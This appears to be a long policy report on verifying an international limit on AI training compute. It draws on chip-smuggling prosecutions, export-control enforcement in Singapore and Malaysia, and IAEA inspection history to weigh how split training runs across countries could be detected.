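The draft by Scher and colleagues does not prevent inspectors from entering sites in several countries at once, but its timetable makes this difficult. Each host state has up to 24 hours to admit inspectors, so one country might open a site immediately and another almost a day later. Officials may watch a site during the wait and search people and vehicles that leave, but this would not stop anyone inside from deleting data. Setting the same entry time for every site would be safer. The draft's suggestion that inspectors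 should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours of an airport would also help.

The limit of 20 challenge inspections per country each year would rarely matter if the twelve sites were each in a different country. But if they were all in one country, inspecting each one once would use up more than half of that country's yearly allowance.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem. If twelve governments each had an independent 95% chance of keeping the plan secret, the chance that none of them leaked it would be only 54%. The monitoring body should therefore tell host states as late as possible. It could not delay telling the United States or China, because each would learn of a search on its own territory when the Council voted on it.

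Inspectors would depend less on surprise if the evidence were already stored safely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can verify the cluster's activity later. If such devices worked and covered every declared site, an operator warned of an inspection could stop a run but not erase the record. The proposal does not address undeclared chips.

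### Finding one site or all twelve

Suppose a developer uses twelve undeclared sites and the authorities have a 30% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The 30% is invented for illustration. The authorities would have a 98.6% chance (1 − 0.7^12) of finding at least one site, but only about a one in two million chance (0.3^12) of finding all twelve.

In the example at the start of this section, the authorities need all twelve sites to prove that the run exceeded the limit. A bigger violation would be only slightly easier to prove. If the run were twice the limit, seven of the twelve sites would be enough, but the chance of finding at least seven would still be only about 4%.

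Proving the total therefore depends on what other countries do after the first site is discovered. Records there might show who paid for the chips and which other sites exchanged data with it. If these clues gave each host state a 90% chance of finding and documenting its own site, the chance that all eleven remaining investigations would succeed would be 31%. At 99% each, it would be 90%. If the total exceeded the limit by only a small amount, one uncooperative government could still prevent proof of the violation.

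Investigators might not need to visit every site, though, because the training code at the first one might specify how much data and how many chips the whole run was meant to use. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an undeclared group of more than 16 H100s is also a violation. The monitoring body could act against the first site on that basis alone and use evidence about the total mainly to find the others.

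The 98.6% figure depends heavily on the chances being independent. They probably would not be, because one developer would choose all the sites and hide them in similar ways. Suppose the developer is equally likely to be skilled, with a 5% chance of discovery at each site, or careless, with a 55% chance. The average chance per site is still 30%, but the chance of finding at least one site falls to 73%. The chance of finding all twelve rises to about one in 2,600, because a careless developer makes the same mistakes everywhere.

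A developer could also choose countries that rarely check for violations. If each of the twelve sites had an independent 5% chance of being found, the authorities would have a 46% chance of finding at least one. Using different methods of detection would help to keep the chances independent. Satellites might miss all twelve buildings for the same reason, but an employee at one of them could still report the violation.

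### What governments would hold back

To follow up a discovery, governments would have to share information they normally keep secret. Companies would object first, because records of a training run can reveal valuable methods and data. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could examine code and data at the site but could not remove data or storage devices. This would protect secrets but make it harder for inspectors in different countries to compare their findings.

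The share of a run that took place at military and intelligence sites would be the hardest to measure, because foreign inspectors would have less access there. If a state reported a figure for a military site but would not let anyone check it, the overall total would be no more reliable than that figure.

The "third party rule", or originator control, also bars a government from passing on intelligence without permission from the agency that supplied it. Scher and colleagues note that the rule may even prevent disclosure to oversight bodies. If Britain, for example, told France about a suspected site in a third country, France might be unable to warn that country or explain to the monitoring body why it wanted an inspection. Several countries could therefore each have part of the evidence but not be allowed to combine it.

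Scher and colleagues suggest adapting such rules to protect sensitive information in their scheme, but this would conflict with the monitoring body's duty to give the United States and China all its information. An American agency that reported a suspicious building in China would be telling the Chinese government what it had noticed, and perhaps how. Chinese agencies would have the same problem when reporting sites in the United States. Both countries would probably withhold their best intelligence until they were ready to demand an inspection.

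Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to trace every chip through distributors and resellers in several jurisdictions, because investigators would need access to foreign companies' records and possibly their premises. A standing agreement between governments could provide this access. Without one, the authorities might have to negotiate access during an investigation, when they could have only days to act.

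### More assurance, fewer secrets

The War on the Rocks article argues that these conflicts would get worse as monitoring improved. Its example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. To check that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same information could show how fast a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national-security work.

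The article draws on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so states can count them without learning much else. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks may also see valuable commercial processes. AI clusters fall in between, because they are large industrial installations that both companies and armies can use.

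Better analysis would help spies as well as inspectors. Even simple totals, collected regularly, might reveal how often a company runs experiments. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from data it hands over today. The article therefore calls for "filterability", meaning the inspected country can confirm that monitors collected and kept only what they needed. It describes the idea that this could be achieved against a determined state as conjecture.

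Some of the necessary tools are well understood, including long-established cryptographic methods for adding up secret numbers without revealing them. Suppose that three countries hosted 4, 5 and 3 units of a run's compute. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each country then publishes the sum of the three numbers it holds. The published sums add up to 12, but no country learns another's figure unless two of them combine the numbers they hold. However, this would not stop a dishonest government from entering a false figure.

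Checking the figures is harder. MIRI suggests that inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work on hardware both sides trust. With the right design, they could do this without seeing the code, the training data or the finished model. Scher and Thiergart call such hardware "a tall order". They think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but add that physical access can often replace missing technology.

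In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. They accept that this would expose company secrets, but argue that the loss would be smaller than it seems because states can already steal most of these secrets through hacking and bribery.

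Choussat and Khoja's plan would suit split runs especially well. Someone has to coordinate the sites, so an inspector in the developer's office could see the whole run wherever the chips were. That would remove much of the need to combine twelve national totals. But the plan works only for companies that inspectors know about. To find secret projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip sales records, satellites and electricity data, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Their argument about theft is also less convincing for military sites, which are usually better protected than companies.

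Sharing commercial secrets could weaken the limit. Inspectors would learn each company's best training methods, and their governments might pass these on to developers at home, who could then build more capable models under the same compute limit.

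## The record of chip export controls across borders

No government has enforced a compute limit, but the United States has tried for four years to keep its best AI chips out of China. American officials have had to follow the chips through other countries, where they have no power to search a warehouse or arrest a trader. Although the export controls restrict who may have chips rather than how much computation a training run may use, they are the closest existing example of a compute rule that needs many countries to help enforce it.

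### How American rules reach foreign data centres

Since 2022 the United States has required an export licence for the most powerful chips, and it normally refuses licences for China. American companies design these chips, but TSMC makes the vast majority of them in Taiwan. The US government claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the version for advanced AI chips applies worldwide. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), the controls follow a chip "in perpetuity", so a foreign data centre may be liable even if it only hosts a customer's servers. A dealer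 in Malaysia who resold a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese buyer could also break American law.

The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad goes further by requiring suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give such a company more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the total includes "linked data centers" that share work. American law already counts chips at separate sites together, as regulators would have to do for a split training run. The threshold is low enough to matter under the strictest proposals, since 750 H100s at half speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The rule took effect only on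 19 November, so nobody knows yet how well foreign operators will comply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, relies heavily on suppliers. If the operator of a foreign data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. BIS also depends on other governments to admit its officers and seize diverted chips.

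The new rule gives the governments of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil a reason to help enforce export controls. Most buyers in these countries now need a licence for advanced chips, and BIS will consider how well each country enforces the controls and cooperates with American officials. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS is small for this task. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that the administration has asked for 1,077 positions in the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the export control workforce. Congress has also provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, though neither is among the main transit points in the cases below.

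### What prosecutors have proved

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. The largest cases include a few guilty pleas, but the allegations are much bigger.

| Case | Value | Guilty pleas | Other defendants |
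|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, announced December 2025 | At least $160 million | A Texas businessman and his company | Prosecutors charged two more businessmen |
| Super Micro, charged March 2026 | About $2.5 billion alleged | A contractor, to four counts | A co-founder of the company denies the charges, and a sales manager is a fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer, charged October 2026 | More than $300 million alleged | None reported | Police arrested the owner |

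Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Justice Department's announcement, gives the details of Operation Gatekeeper. In the first transaction, the Texas company bought 60 circuit boards that each hold up to eight H100s. A courier collected them in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The Wire China found that they met little difficulty on the way. At half speed, 480 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed ceiling, in seven weeks. Officials at any of these stops could therefore have passed along enough chips to exceed that ceiling, and none of them had to look at the whole journey.

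The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is roughly the value of the servers that prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Prosecutors put a firm figure on only part of the diversion, at least $510 million in a few weeks of spring 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. They did not charge Super Micro itself, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

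A Commerce Department officer inspected a warehouse in that case and saw the replicas described earlier. Physical access was not enough because the officer checked only one place at one time, after the real servers had allegedly left. Records from customs officers and data centres further along the route might have revealed the discrepancy, but other governments held them.

The investigations were also slow. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges about two and a half years later. The Earthmade shipments allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, but US authorities announced the arrest only in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. A lawyer whom Gerut interviewed said that most such investigations take years. Prosecutors can still punish smugglers and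 deter others after such a delay, but a monitoring body would often have only weeks to stop a training run.

Punishment has been easier when the offender has a lot to lose in the United States. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Individual smugglers may face less. In June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, Clough (2026) reported in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*. The shell companies that often resell chips in third countries disappear, the researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

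### Singapore's own laws

In February 2025 Singapore's police, acting on an anonymous tip, raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three men with fraud. The police suspected that someone had lied about the final destination of servers supplied by Dell and Super Micro, which had come to Singapore and then gone on to Malaysia. Such a lie would be a crime in Singapore whether or not the shipment broke American export law.

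Singapore needed information from other countries to pursue the case. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," said the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, in the *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Singapore asked the United States for documents from the suppliers and asked Malaysia where the servers had gone next. Shanmugam said the final charges would depend on the answers, and that no country could deal with an international chain of this kind alone.

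Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* that the case had grown to five people and six companies by November 2026. The newest defendant faces 41 charges over 917 servers, with the next hearing set for January 2027. The investigation had not established that the servers reached China. Singapore may still win convictions, since its charges concern dishonesty and the proceeds of crime, but a monitoring body could not learn from them where the chips were.

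The United States has not always shared information with Singapore either. Three weeks after US prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, a member of parliament asked whether the US government had told Singapore about any local involvement. Shanmugam replied in *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026) that it had not approached his government, and that Singapore would investigate only breaches of its own laws. There may have been no Singaporean involvement to report, but if there was, local police would have had to begin investigating without the American evidence.

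Singapore has reasons both to help enforce American chip controls and to avoid involvement. Ministers want to protect the country's reputation as an honest place to do business, and its access to the latest technology. But its export law follows controls agreed among many countries, including those of the UN Security Council, and the American chip controls are not among them, according to Tiger Brokers' *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Local companies also have to deal with Chinese rules. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore based firms* answers a question about both American technology restrictions and Chinese controls on rare earths.

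### Malaysia's permits

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits, under its own law, for high-performance American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. Owners must give 30 days' notice and tell the government if they have reason to suspect misuse, according to Today Headline's *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling*. At least one important transit country therefore already requires advance notice, and its notice period is longer than the 14 days that Scher and colleagues propose for moving chips under their treaty.

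American pressure was probably a major reason Malaysia tightened its rules on moving American AI chips. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reports that Malaysia faced a 25% tariff on its exports to the United States, with a higher rate for goods that other countries sent through Malaysia to avoid duties. An analyst quoted in the article thought the trade ministry also wanted to keep Malaysia from becoming a target of chip controls. Malaysia had attracted billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which would be worth much less without Nvidia's chips.

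The permits cover the movement of chips but not how they are used. A month earlier, Malaysia had begun checking reports that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives of data to train models on chips in local data centres, according to Fortune (2025). The engineers reportedly planned to take the finished models home. No chip would have crossed a border, so an export permit would not have revealed the training. For a compute limit, detecting such training is more important than detecting chip movements.

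Malaysia is moving closer to what a treaty would require. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose the chips they import and the power they use. Officials could compare the two figures to spot a site whose chips were missing, or one that used far more power than its declared chips needed.

### One company and several governments

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how these powers combine. American investigators began looking into the company in 2024 over the possible diversion of chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. That month, BIS officers and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed's premises together and interviewed its chief executive, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The US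 Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By mid-November 2026, the American authorities had announced no charges.

By then, the three governments' investigations had reached different stages. HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reported that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, though they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. After months of investigation, Malaysian officials still did not know whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had sent any chips abroad. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that it had. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

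Agencies within one government can also fail to coordinate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly on 13 November that the Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The department added it ten days later, along with six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies diverting chips. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes a senator asking why it had taken so long. The investigation may have begun more than two years before the listing.

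The American account shows that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In an October 2025 letter, sent before that account was published, Senator Tom Cotton's office noted that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down that summer. Nvidia's decision is a simpler explanation for the end of the purchases than the crackdown. If that explanation is right, the most effective step was a decision by the one supplier that Megaspeed could not easily replace.

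### What trade records reveal

The nonprofit research group C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace diverted chips. Its study, published in September 2026, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

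That is an average of $268,000 a shipment. At the price given earlier, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a typical shipment would be worth eight or nine H100s, roughly one standard server. All 50 would be worth about 430 H100s, which at half speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in eight weeks. The shipments included older and less powerful models, and C4ADS does not suggest that one buyer received them all. But they show that a low ceiling would require customs officers to notice shipments as small as these.

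C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes had procured. These records are weaker evidence than proof of delivery. For example, one of the four cases in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) was a tender that the university had not yet awarded.

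The third finding involves much more money. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS reports that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This does not establish diversion, since the imports could have been lawful. Separately, journalists calculated that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered about 86,000. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, or the catalogue might have been incomplete.

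C4ADS believes its figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it could count only chips that a document named. The 50 shipments it counted were worth about 0.5% of the sum alleged in the Super Micro case alone. Public trade records can therefore prove that a route exists, but they provide very little information about how much goes along it. C4ADS attributes China's success partly to gaps in "jurisdictional coordination", and recommends lasting cooperation between BIS and its regional partners, with checks on the buyer after each sale.

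### How many chips got through

Researchers have used models to estimate the total that reached China. The table gives their central figures and 90% ranges, from Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
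| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The similar results are less reassuring because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. CNAS (2025) also describes its own figure as an extrapolation from known cases.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total in two ways. On the supply side, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting down for false or exaggerated claims and up for cases nobody had noticed gave about 530,000. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of sellers journalists had found in China by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000. The final figure blends the two estimates.

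Almost 90% of the allegedly smuggled chips come from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. No defendant in the Super Micro case had admitted anything when Epoch AI published its estimate, and the Megaspeed case has still not led to charges. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

The larger uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and the press had discovered between 10% and 80% of it, most likely 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the alleged 300,000 were all real, the total would be 375,000 at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%. Detected cases alone aren't enough to determine which total is closer. More prosecutions wouldn't settle the question either, because they could result from more smuggling or better policing.

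Even at the low end, 290,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed ceiling, in under three months. Many different buyers probably own these chips, but chips that leaked one or two at a time may still end up in the same data centre. A developer would need less than a thousandth of them to reach the lowest ceiling.

### Location checks in law and in products

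If a chip's location could be verified directly, countries would have less need to trace it from one country to the next. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to add this capability. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, but in a weaker form that did not require companies to build in location tracking, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Senate put its version into the annual defence bill.

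Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last of the responsible committee leaders agreed on 3 December to keep the measure in the final defence bill. Both houses still have to pass the bill, though they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then have to require a mechanism for tracking exported chips or monitoring the owner's stock of them. Monitoring the stock might amount to better bookkeeping, which would not help much against an owner who falsifies the records.

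Nvidia already has a product of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the software, which sends information about each chip, including its location, to a service Nvidia runs. The software cannot switch a chip off. When Nvidia first released it, Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

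That objection is weakening. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use the software, so they can prove to BIS where their chips are. It also plans physical inspections after delivery. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Even if each matched two H100s, they would make up only about 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

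A treaty could not adopt this system unchanged. The data go to an American company for audits by the American government, and China would hardly accept that as proof of where anyone's chips were. The monitoring body would need its own access to the data and an equivalent system for Huawei's chips.

### What consent would change

The export controls are US policy, and China, their main target, opposes them. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Gerut that the controls abuse the idea of national security and violate fair competition. Selling the restricted chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI, and reporters have found dozens of traders who offer them. If China joined a treaty, its own police would have to look for unregistered chips. Under a treaty, Singapore could also enforce the limit as its own law, without first having to find a false statement on a customs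 form.

Rules that countries agree to jointly might also be steadier. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips in the case, to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that the licence conditions would be hard to audit once the chips were in China. A foreign official has little reason to spend months on a shipment that Washington may soon permit. Treaty members could still loosen a limit, but only together.

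Smuggling would also become less profitable, because members could buy chips legally and run them under supervision. The remaining buyers would be those who wanted to avoid supervision. Sellers in China can advertise fairly openly today, which is how journalists found enough of them for Epoch AI's second estimate. If China enforced a ban, the trade would probably shrink, and what remained would be less visible and harder to study.

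Other countries' cooperation with the controls also depends on American power. When Malaysia introduced permits, it had to consider tariffs and its supply of Nvidia chips. Members of a treaty could put similar pressure on most countries that neglected their duties, but less easily on the United States. If Washington let an American company exceed the limit, Malaysia could not threaten to cut off the company's chips. China could restrict exports of rare earths, but few other governments have comparable leverage.

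## The record of nuclear and chemical inspectors

Nuclear and chemical inspectors visit countries that have signed treaties to let them in. This gives them an easier start than the United States, which tracks its chips through countries that never agreed to its export controls. But inspectors still depend on each government for access, and several governments have hidden weapons programmes from them or shut them out.

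### Iraq's undeclared programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. In one year, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

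Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked whether a country's declaration was accurate, and rarely whether it was complete. On routine visits they could go only to agreed points in declared facilities. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly counted reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were also working on a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to accept much more intrusive inspections.

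The agency's rules already allowed a "special inspection" of other places if a state's information was inadequate. But the agency had to consult the state first, and it needed a reason for suspicion, which inspectors who saw only declared buildings were unlikely to find.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the most significant changes in the agency's system to the years after 1991. In 1993 the agency began to sort possible reforms into those it could make under existing agreements and those that needed new legal powers. The new powers went into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can adopt on top of their existing agreements. A country that does so must report more of its nuclear activities, including research and trade in equipment, and inspectors can ask to see undeclared places to settle a question. An IAEA glossary gives the normal notice as at least 24 hours. For another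 building at a site where inspectors are already working, the notice can be two hours or less, which would have helped inspectors at Tuwaitha.

By the end of 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol was in force in 144 countries, but it is voluntary, and the countries that worried the agency most could avoid it. North Korea and Syria under Bashar al-Assad never adopted it, and Iran applied it for a few years but stopped in 2021. A compute treaty could avoid this weakness by including the right to search for undeclared facilities from the start, as Scher and colleagues propose.

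Iraq also showed that more access does not always bring certainty. UN inspectors searched the country for chemical and biological weapons for most of the 1990s and still could not guarantee that none remained. A US-led coalition invaded in 2003, partly because of those suspected weapons, and found no stockpiles.

### Counting everything at the same time

A government can also deceive inspectors by moving material between declared sites. Suppose two power stations should each have 100 fuel assemblies, but ten are missing from one of them. If inspectors visit the stations a month apart, the operators can show them the same ten assemblies at both, and the inspectors will count 200 when only 190 exist. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it with simultaneous inspections, in which teams visit two or more facilities at once or within a short period.

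At fuel factories, the agency can make random visits at short notice instead. The operator regularly sends its stock records to an electronic mailbox, so it has committed to a figure before it learns that inspectors are coming. Data centres could do the same with their records of chips and computing jobs.

The agency defines simultaneous inspections as covering facilities in one state. When material crosses a border, the sending and receiving countries both report the transfer, and the agency checks that the reports match. Inspectors can also measure the material before it leaves or after it arrives. This works because both governments report to the agency. In the chip-smuggling cases, no single body received records from American, Singaporean and Malaysian officials.

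The agency also has targets for how quickly it should notice that material is missing. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, and estimates how long the country would need to turn it into metal bomb parts. The first three columns of the table come from the current IAEA glossary, and the last comes from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
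|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals roughly follow the conversion times, except for metal. A country that removed plutonium metal just after an inspection could shape it into bomb parts well before the month ended. The agency can set longer goals for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

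Inspectors also watch for what the agency calls protracted diversion, in which someone removes many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. A developer could do something similar by splitting a training run into shares that each fall below a reporting threshold. To catch slow losses, inspectors take what a plant held at the start of a period, add what it received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what it holds at the end. The agency usually sets the chance of a false alarm in these tests at 5% or less. If it ran one test a year at each of 1,400 facilities, it could expect up to 70 false alarms a year.

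A body monitoring compute could likewise base its goals on how long a cluster needs to reach the limit. A large cluster could reach the lowest proposed ceiling in a few days, according to the earlier timing calculation, so monthly visits would be too infrequent.

### A supply network in several countries

The agency assesses each country separately for whether it could acquire enough material for a bomb. This approach made it hard to notice a network that had spread equipment production across several countries.

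In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For Libya's order, a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts, a South African company built piping systems, Turkish workshops supplied electrical equipment and traders in Dubai arranged shipments. The Malaysian company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Like the twelve regulators in the earlier example, officials in each country could see only a small part of the project.

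Intelligence services uncovered Khan's network after it had been selling nuclear equipment for more than a decade. American and British agencies watched its members and recruited sources among them. In October 2003, the German owner of the ship BBC China diverted it to Italy at the agencies' request, and officials there found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later, Libya gave up its weapons programme and opened its sites and records to inspectors. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

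The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw such trade by private groups and to control its exports. Each state still enforces those laws itself.

The Libyan case supports the idea that one good source can expose activity in many countries. But investigators had two advantages they might lack with a split training run. The centrifuge parts had to travel to Libya, so officials could intercept them, whereas the chips in a split run can stay where they are. Libya, the customer, also decided to tell inspectors what it had bought. In a split run, the developer is the customer, so its own staff might be the only people who could report it.

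### Governments that refused access

In 1992, inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the treaty, and did so in 2003. It has not admitted inspectors since 2009, according to *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices "Serious Concern" As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment* (Birchall, 2026).

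The agency now monitors North Korea's programme from outside the country. VOA's *IAEA "북한 영변 핵시설 가동 지속…강선 농축시설도 운영 중"* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, described a new building at Yongbyon, the North's main nuclear complex, that resembled a known enrichment plant in size, power supply and cooling capacity. People looking for hidden data centres use much the same clues. Birchall adds that construction of an extension to an older plant had been under way since mid-September and that its exterior was complete by late October. The agency can follow construction closely, but it cannot measure what the plants produce, and detecting them has not stopped North Korea from building them.

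Syria concealed a reactor that it was building with North Korean help. Israel bombed the building in 2007. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, and they found traces of uranium. Syria then refused further visits. In 2011 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Syria had broken its obligations and reported the country to the Security Council, which took no action.

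Inspectors got answers after Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria's new government let Grossi visit the site in August 2026, and Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) describes inspections and excavations there. The agency found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026). Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Grossi called the reactor's design very efficient for making weapons material. The board closed the case unanimously on 9 September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026). Inspectors had been right about the reactor, but settling the case took a change of government and 19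 years from the bombing.

Iran is the most important current case. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites, and inspectors then confirmed violations (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits.

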